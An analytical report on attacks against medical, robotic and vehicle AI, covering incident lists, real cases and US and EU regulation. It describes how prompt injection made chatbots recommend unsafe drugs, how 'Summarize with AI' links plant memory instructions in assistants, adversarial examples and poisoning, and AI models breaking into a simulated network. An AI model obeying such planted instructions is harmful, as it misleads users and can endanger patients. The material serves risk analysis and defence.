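| Assistant opens a window | A lock or fixed hours | Whether the resident wanted it open |

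An attacker could also target the controller's own sensor, as researchers did with lasers against lidar. The attacker would then have to deceive two different systems at once, which is much harder than putting up a sign.

Refusing a command is safe only if the machine has something safe to do instead. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a drone with a failing battery has to land somewhere, and a robotic arm supporting a patient can't safely freeze or let go. *Physical AI* lists recovery, safe shutdown and human takeover among a robot's safety mechanisms. Engineers have to choose these fallback actions in advance and keep them outside the model's control, or an attacker who manipulates the model could redirect them too.

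## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Nearly all the attacks described so far were tests by researchers. Public lists of AI incidents are the obvious place to look for real attacks. The entries and cases discussed here, which run to early December 2026, include no confirmed integrity attack that injured someone, but they are only a selection from much longer lists, so they can't rule one out. Neither Abtahi nor Elnawawy and colleagues knew of any real attacks in their narrower fields.

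### Three lists that count different things

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The AI Incident Database is a public archive in which human editors group news reports and official documents by event. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, with case studies.

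The lists have no common standard for what to include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have.

EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 68 case studies in the MITRE catalogue and calls them all "real-world". But MITRE's *threat informed defense to secure ai* (2024) describes a batch of new cases as based on real attacks or "realistic red teaming exercises", in which friendly testers play the attacker, so the total is not a count of crimes. At least one case was a real attack, which caused financial losses but did not endanger anyone's health. MITRE (2023) reports that someone deceived a face recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, causing losses of more than $77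 million.

The AI Incident Database has stricter rules. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and an AI system that probably affected whether or how the harm happened. A paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable counts as an "issue", a separate category for harm that has not yet happened or become known. The database normally excludes attack demonstrations that harmed nobody.

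These rules keep out false alarms, but they also exclude some failed attacks. An event is a near miss if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. By the same logic, an attack on an insulin pump might not qualify if the pump's own dose limit prevented the overdose. The database will therefore leave out more of the attacks on products with better safeguards.

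### How an experiment becomes an injury

These lists can treat the same research very differently. One example is the study in which Lee and colleagues got chatbots to recommend thalidomide and other unsafe treatments in simulated conversations. A computer program played the patients, so nobody could have taken the drugs. OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026) nevertheless files the study as an AI incident and gives the type of harm as physical injury. Its automated explanation is that the high success rates indicate "realized risk rather than mere potential".

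*Prescription for Trouble*, a page by PointGuard AI, a company that sells AI security software, cites the OECD entry. It calls the study a "security breach" and gives it a severity score of 6.1 out of 10, though it also says that no patient injury was confirmed. Anyone searching for attacks on medical AI could mistake the two pages for two records of a real attack, when both describe the same experiment.

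The AI Incident Database holds a newspaper article about the same study, Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). Under the editors' rules, the study would count as an issue, not an incident. Because the database archives press reports, it also preserves a mistake in the article. The article reports that the manipulated advice persisted in more than 80% of cases for all three models, but the paper's figure for Claude 3 Haiku was 39%.

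The OECD monitor also records some potential harms as if they had happened. OECD's *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* lists physical injury because doctors and others feared that Doctronic's automated renewals could harm patients. *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail, Enabling Spread of Health Disinformation* (2025) describes a study of weak safeguards as a case of realised harm to public health. These entries may be useful as warnings, but a researcher who counted every entry marked "physical injury" would greatly overstate how many people AI attacks have hurt.

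In an older sample of 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, coders judged 72 to be accidents and 4 to be deliberate or expected, and they couldn't tell for the other 24. Even those four may not have involved tampering with an AI system. For example, a fraudster who uses a voice generator to imitate someone's child is acting deliberately, but the generator works as its maker intended.

### The nearest real cases

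Several real events come close to an integrity attack that injures someone, but each lacks at least one part.

| Case | Did someone deceive an AI system? | Was there bodily harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations planted in AI assistants | Companies tried, with varying success | None reported |
| Traffic cones on robotaxis | No, the cones were real obstacles | None known |
| Tyres on Russian aircraft | Possibly | Unknown |
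| Ransomware at Synnovis | No | Yes, including a contribution to one death |

### Companies that plant recommendations

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to influence what AI assistants remember. A button on a web page, labelled "Summarize with AI", opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives this instruction as the user's own words, although the user only wanted a summary. If the assistant saves the instruction, it can affect later conversations, much as Doctronic's stored summaries carried a false dose into a new chat.

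Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in industries including finance, law and health. One health service wanted assistants to treat it as a source of expertise in future. Free tools generate the links, so a company needs almost no technical skill to make them. The true number of companies is probably higher, because the count would miss buttons on web pages that nobody shared by email.

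The OECD monitor also filed this finding as an incident. Its entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), gives the number of companies behind the prompts as over 50, but that is apparently the number of prompts.

Microsoft's finding is good evidence that outsiders try to manipulate the assistants people use every day, including for health advice, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how often the advice changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks on its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's examples of harm are hypothetical, and none is medical. They include a business owner who loses the company's reserves on cryptocurrency and a parent who gets misleading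 advice about a child's game.

A planted recommendation could still injure someone without the company intending it. A seriously ill person might follow an assistant's suggestion to try a clinic's unproven treatment first, and so delay proven treatment. Microsoft also points out that many of these websites have comment sections. An assistant that trusts the whole site may give extra weight to a stranger's comment, so the stranger could exploit trust that the company planted for advertising.

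### Cones and tyres

In July 2023 activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars operated by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped until someone removed the cone. The activists opposed plans to let the two companies expand their taxi services in the city.

The cone on the bonnet was real, so the cars' sensors received no false information. The activists exploited a cautious rule for what to do next, which makes this closer to an attack on availability than on integrity. Their actions show that people will interfere with driverless cars in public and can do so without a laser or any knowledge of the software, but not that anyone wants to make a car hit something. Stopping a car is usually safer than deceiving it, although a car that stops in the wrong place can delay an ambulance or cause a collision behind it.

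In 2023 satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings and bodies of bombers at a Russian air base. If the usual explanation is right, this was an attempt to deceive machine vision. Some missiles compare the view from their camera with a stored image of the target, and the tyres would break up the aircraft's outline. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

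Russia hasn't confirmed this purpose, and observers have also suggested that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. There is no public evidence that the tyres made a missile miss. Some image-matching missiles may also use a fixed comparison instead of a learned model. Still, the case suggests that an organisation with a lot to lose may try a cheap physical disguise even if it can't be sure that it works. The deception was also defensive. If it worked, it would protect the aircraft and anyone nearby, although a missile that missed could hit someone else.

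### Ransomware at Synnovis

Ransomware has harmed patients without deceiving any AI system. On 3 June 2024 criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. Staff couldn't match patients' blood types as quickly as usual, so hospitals relied more on type O blood, which is safe for most people. The health service asked type O donors to give blood.

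A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

Doctors knew that results were missing, a warning that altered results would not have given them. They could therefore repeat tests, send samples elsewhere or move patients, which limited the harm but took time.

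The visible outage also helped investigators, who knew when it began and which tests it delayed, and could compare those dates with a patient's treatment. Even so, about a year passed before the death was publicly linked to the outage. If an attacker altered a test result instead, there might be no outage to investigate, and the hospital would first have to suspect that a plausible number was false.

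Hospitals already plan for sudden outages. Even so, the US patient safety organisation ECRI ranked lack of preparation for a sudden loss of electronic systems second among health technology hazards for 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*. The top hazard was the misuse of AI chatbots, which can harm people even when there is no attacker.

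### Why there are so few recorded cases

One explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. A ransomware gang can lock every file in a hospital and demand payment without understanding any of them. To change a diagnosis, it would have to find the right patient and produce a believable error, and it would have nothing to sell unless it revealed the change. People do deceive AI systems when they can profit directly, as the tax fraud and the planted recommendations show. The phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe fit this pattern.

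AI has also had little unsupervised control over people's bodies. Physicians still approve every renewal in the first phase of the Utah pilot, and most automated insulin systems calculate doses with older methods rather than neural networks. Driverless taxis are the main exception among the systems discussed so far, but they are recent. This explanation will weaken as companies remove human approval from more decisions.

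Both of these explanations imply that real attacks are rare. Two others imply that some have happened without anyone recording them.

A manipulated result can look like an ordinary mistake. Almost none of the physicians in the neurocritical care experiment suspected that the AI was steering them. An AI system that misses a tumour because of an attack produces the same report as one that misses it by mistake. Unless the hospital has kept the original scan and the system's logs, it may never be able to tell whether an attack occurred.

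Even when someone suspects tampering, the case may not reach a public list, because none of the three organisations can force a hospital or a company to report an attack. Manufacturers of medical devices must by law report some injuries, but a manufacturer that mistakes tampering for a malfunction will report it as a malfunction.

A simple calculation shows how much an empty list can prove. Let r be the chance that an injury from tampering becomes public as such, and N the number of injuries. If the cases are independent:

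$$P(\text{no public case}) = (1-r)^N$$

Suppose investigators recognise 5% of such injuries as tampering, and half of those become public. Then r, the share of injuries that become public cases, is 2.5%. The chance of no public case would be 36% with 40 injuries and 0.6% with 200. Both percentages behind r are guesses, but if they are right, a complete list with no cases would be plausible after dozens of injuries and very unlikely after hundreds. For ransomware, r is much closer to 1 because an outage is hard to hide, so comparing the public records of the two kinds of attack exaggerates how much rarer integrity attacks are.

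Lack of motive seems to be the best explanation for the lack of recorded criminal cases. Lack of access explains much less, because ransomware gangs have repeatedly broken into health care networks and could have altered records. The argument from motive is weaker for an attacker who wants to hurt a particular person, because that attacker doesn't need to sell anything. They would also want the injury to look natural, so the public record is an especially poor guide to whether such deliberate attacks have happened.

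### Break-ins for $168

Past attacks are a good guide to future ones only if attacks keep taking about as much effort, and the effort needed to break into a network has begun to fall quickly. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the UK institute had built. In April, the institute had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The network in the December report had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

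The institute spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The table gives the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

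The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools without human help.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit what public users can do with the model. So the result doesn't show that a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a hospital for $168.

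Hospitals may be easier targets than the simulated network in other respects, however. The network followed many recommended security practices, whereas Mirsky and colleagues found unencrypted scans and exposed passwords at the hospital they tested. Fierce Healthcare reports that ECRI's list of hazards also includes the security of old medical devices, in eighth place. In *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026), experts describe the sector's weak security as a danger to patients, and the article attributes that weakness to regulatory failures, tight budgets and industry consolidation.

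An attacker could avoid a company's safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to the AI Security Institute, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber skills in 2025. The institute has since measured a smaller gap. If the old gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested in November 2026, open-weight models would match it between May and September 2027. The institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

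Criminals are already using AI to break into networks, though so far with familiar methods. In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. AI was helping to find many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and more cheaply, often with open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In December, the NCSC told all organisations that progress in AI had changed the risks they face (NCSC, 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*).

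Cheaper break-ins will probably lead to more ransomware before they lead to more false diagnoses, because they don't change which attacks make money. The larger change may be that more people can attack a particular person. Someone who wanted to alter one patient's scan used to need a strong motive, the skill to enter the hospital's network and the patience to find the right file. If an AI agent can supply the skill and patience for a few hundred dollars, the motive may be enough. Past years, when few people had all three, are therefore a poor guide to how often such attacks would happen.

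Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon discovered a serious weakness in a product that hospitals use worldwide (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). The weakness exposed sensitive data, and Google did not name the supplier. Finding such a flaw protects patients only after the supplier has written a fix and the hospital has installed it, and some old devices may never get one.

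## What regulators require of manufacturers

Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected medical devices to plan for fixing security flaws. The European Union's AI Act goes further by naming data poisoning and adversarial examples, but its requirements for medical devices don't take effect until August 2028. Carmakers in the EU and Japan must follow a UN cybersecurity regulation that the US has not adopted.

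### US medical devices

Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA counts a device with a USB port or a Bluetooth link as able to connect to the internet, so the section covers new insulin pumps as well as software that reads scans.

A company that applies to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security and supply patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones. Failing to maintain these processes or supply these patches is a prohibited act under federal law. The section took effect on 29 March 2023 and applies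 to new applications, so an older device is exempt until its maker changes it enough to need a new application.

Section 524B doesn't mention AI or name any kind of attack. The FDA's guidance is more detailed but not binding, and the agency uses "should" for steps it recommends rather than requires. The most relevant recommendation is that manufacturers' threat models should assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or resend data on it. The device that Mirsky and colleagues hid behind a CT scanner had this kind of access.

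Under the guidance, manufacturers should also assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, rather than estimate the probability of an attack from past incidents. A company would therefore have trouble using the lack of recorded attacks on similar devices to argue that its own needs little protection.

In January 2025, the FDA published separate draft guidance for AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft lists data poisoning and model evasion (attacks with adversarial examples) among the risks that manufacturers should consider. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their security tests address the model's risks. It wants the tests to include at least fuzz testing, in which testers feed the device malformed input to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which they try to break in.

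Neither test necessarily includes an adversarial example. An adversarial image is a valid file, and random changes rarely have the same effect as changes computed to mislead a model. A device could pass thousands of fuzz tests and still misread an X-ray that an attacker had altered by one grey level.

The FDA had not finalised the draft as of 22 October 2026, according to the security company Blue Goat Cyber. In April, the head of the agency's device centre said it planned to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

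### Does the FDA require attack tests?

Abtahi writes that regulators rarely require tests of how well medical AI withstands attacks. This may or may not be true of the FDA, depending on whether "require" refers to the law, the agency's guidance or what its reviewers ask for.

| Level | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Reasonable assurance of security, with no named test | Yes |
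| Cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | Fuzz and penetration tests, among others | No |
| Draft AI guidance, 2025 | Tests that suit the model's risks, including at least those two | No |
| Review of an application | Answers to the reviewer's questions | In effect, because the company needs permission to sell |

The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including some about data poisoning. According to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reviewers also question companies whose products have only one USB port. This is modest evidence, because the firm gives no figures and sells advice on FDA applications. But it is consistent with the agency's decision to recognise AAMI CR515:2025, a technical report that lists 15 types of threat to medical AI, including poisoning, evasion and altered outputs.

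Abtahi's claim is therefore right about US law but incomplete about FDA review. A company would probably struggle to get a connected device onto the market without any security testing, but it might well succeed with only the usual tests, and none using adversarial examples.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and model poisoning (manipulating pre-trained components used in training). In the US, these attacks appear only in a draft.

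The article doesn't prescribe an attack test or say how resilient a system must be. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets the provider argue that a measure is unnecessary. Technical standards are supposed to make the duty more concrete, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

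| AI system | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency patient triage | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety system in an industrial robot | No, machinery law will set matching requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety system in a car | No, vehicle law will set matching requirements | None fixed |

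Most software that informs a diagnosis or treatment needs an outside assessment under EU device law, so it will count as high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers this settled since the political agreement of May 2026. Device makers had lobbied for a different result. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI received an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices did not.

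Many AI products that read medical scans may not have to comply with Article 15 for years after 2028. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling new units of that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An old model could therefore remain on sale beside a newer one that has to resist adversarial examples. Companies might delay improvements to avoid the new duties, but medical software changes often enough that few could do so for long.

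The 2026 changes also require the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law gives equal protection, so that companies can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. Article 15 is among the articles the Commission may limit. Current device law requires manufacturers to consider information security but doesn't mention poisoning or adversarial examples, so it would be hard to call it equivalent to Article 15. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), a separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving medical devices to the list that already contains cars, and Article 15 would then no longer apply to them directly.

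### Cars

UN Regulation No. 155 has applied to new types of vehicle in the EU since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, confirming that it manages cyber risks from design until after sale. It must then get each type of vehicle approved. Before approval, the carmaker must assess the risks and test whether its protections work, and the authority checks a sample with its own tests. After approval, the carmaker must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

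This regulation sets the clearest duty to test of the three sets of rules, but it may not cover the best-known attack on a car. It defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes false satellite signals and tampering with what a sensor detects, and its example of such tampering is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The list doesn't include stickers on road signs or lasers aimed at lidar by name.

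A carmaker could argue that a sticker is a problem with the road, not a cyber threat. A regulator could reply that the list is not exhaustive and that the carmaker has to consider other relevant risks. The laser attack fits the regulation more easily because the laser acts directly on an electronic sensor.

Rules on automated driving largely rely on UN Regulation No. 155 for security. For example, UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else, requires those systems to comply with No. 155. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems. It is built around a safety case, a structured argument from the manufacturer, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Such a regulation could require a company to explain what its car does when a sign is altered, even if the alteration isn't considered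 a cyber threat.

In the US, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes advice, collects reports of certain crashes involving automated driving and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. California has required companies to certify that their driverless cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks.

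### One tampered scan under both systems

An attacker inside a hospital's network could erase a tumour from a CT scan before an approved AI device reads it. The device would report clear lungs, the radiologist might agree, and the cancer could spread before anyone found it. Checking a digital signature on the scan would help, but testing the AI with adversarial examples would not, because the AI reads the false image correctly.

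In the US, the AI's manufacturer should have considered this attack, because the FDA recommends assuming that someone can alter data on the network. But the AI can check a scan's digital signature only if the scanner signed the scan. The makers of the scanner and the image server are responsible for their own products, and privacy law requires the hospital to protect records from improper alteration. None of these duties clearly requires anyone to test how the whole chain, from the scanner to the radiologist's screen, withstands an attack.

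EU law is similar. Device law already requires each manufacturer to consider information security, and from 2028 Article 15 will require new AI devices to resist outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. Accepting an unsigned scan is arguably such a vulnerability. If the attacker had instead added faint noise to mislead the AI, the duty would apply more clearly to the AI's manufacturer, because Article 15 names that attack.

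Both systems require reports of serious harm, with different deadlines.

| Who must report | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect others | 15 days, or 10 after a death or an unexpected serious decline in health |
| Hospital | 10 working days | Depends on national law |

These deadlines start only when the manufacturer or hospital learns that the device may have contributed to the harm, so tampering goes unreported if the missed tumour it causes looks like an ordinary error. The AI Act will add little, because its reporting duty for medical devices covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

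The attacker is liable for the injury but may be impossible to find. In the US, the patient could sue the hospital for leaving its network open or a manufacturer for selling a defective product. Federal law blocks many suits over devices that went through the FDA's strictest review, but most AI devices get a less strict review. A manufacturer might argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. That defence is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, and the FDA has told manufacturers to treat the exploitation of known flaws and weak security as "reasonably foreseeable".

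A new EU directive makes this defence harder still. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts must consider security requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, and a manufacturer remains fully liable for a defect even if an attacker also contributed to the harm. A court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but the technical evidence is too complex for them to prove it.

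Under either system, the patient would first have to show that someone altered the scan, which may be impossible without the original file.

### Products outside these rules

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. A company that offers a general chatbot and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice can stay outside device law, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. In the US, Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That condition relies on doctors to catch bad advice, which the neurocritical care physicians often failed to do. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

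The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind some general chatbots, to conduct and document adversarial testing. This duty is more explicit than anything in Article 15, but the tests have to look for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. A provider could satisfy it without checking whether a hidden instruction can make its model recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman.

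Other gaps come from where a product is built or used. Utah waived some of its own rules for Doctronic's prescription pilot. Hospitals also build AI models for their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for such models at academic medical centres. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues these models should be neither unregulated nor treated as commercial devices.

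The FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including chatbots made for medical use. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to assess these devices' risks and monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. Even strict rules for these devices wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that the FDA doesn't consider a device.

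### Should attack tests be mandatory?

The best argument for mandatory adversarial tests is that ordinary tests miss manipulation, as they did with the poisoned medical models. Hospitals can't easily run adversarial tests because they rarely have the model's weights or the expertise. A common requirement would also protect careful companies from competitors that save money by skipping the tests. Abtahi proposes adversarial testing as one of several defences and considers current validation practices inadequate.

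Opponents can point out that passing a test may prove little. If a device resists all 300 attacks in a test, its true failure rate against attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is even weaker evidence about attacks of another kind, and a determined attacker will look for one. A fixed test might also lead companies to train their models against its particular attacks.

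Cost matters for simple products, but it is a weaker objection for the most dangerous ones. The FDA already expects security work to increase with risk, so an unconnected thermometer needs much less than one used in a safety-critical control loop. MedTech Europe (2026) objects to overlapping duties under the AI Act and device law, which supports putting the requirement in one place, not dropping it.

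The more serious concern is that manufacturers may test the wrong thing. Many of the attacks that could erase a tumour from a report never touch the AI model, so a manufacturer that spent its whole security budget on adversarial training would still be exposed to all of them. A useful rule would require the manufacturer to state what an attacker could reach, have independent testers attack the complete product from those points, and give the results to the regulator. The testers might alter files on a copy of a hospital network to test a scan reader, or put printed signs beside a test track to test a car.

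Regulators could introduce such a rule before anyone agrees on a pass mark. The rule would give them comparable results to use in setting one, and buyers could ask to see the results. Setting a pass mark now would be premature because nobody knows how well results in these tests predict injuries.
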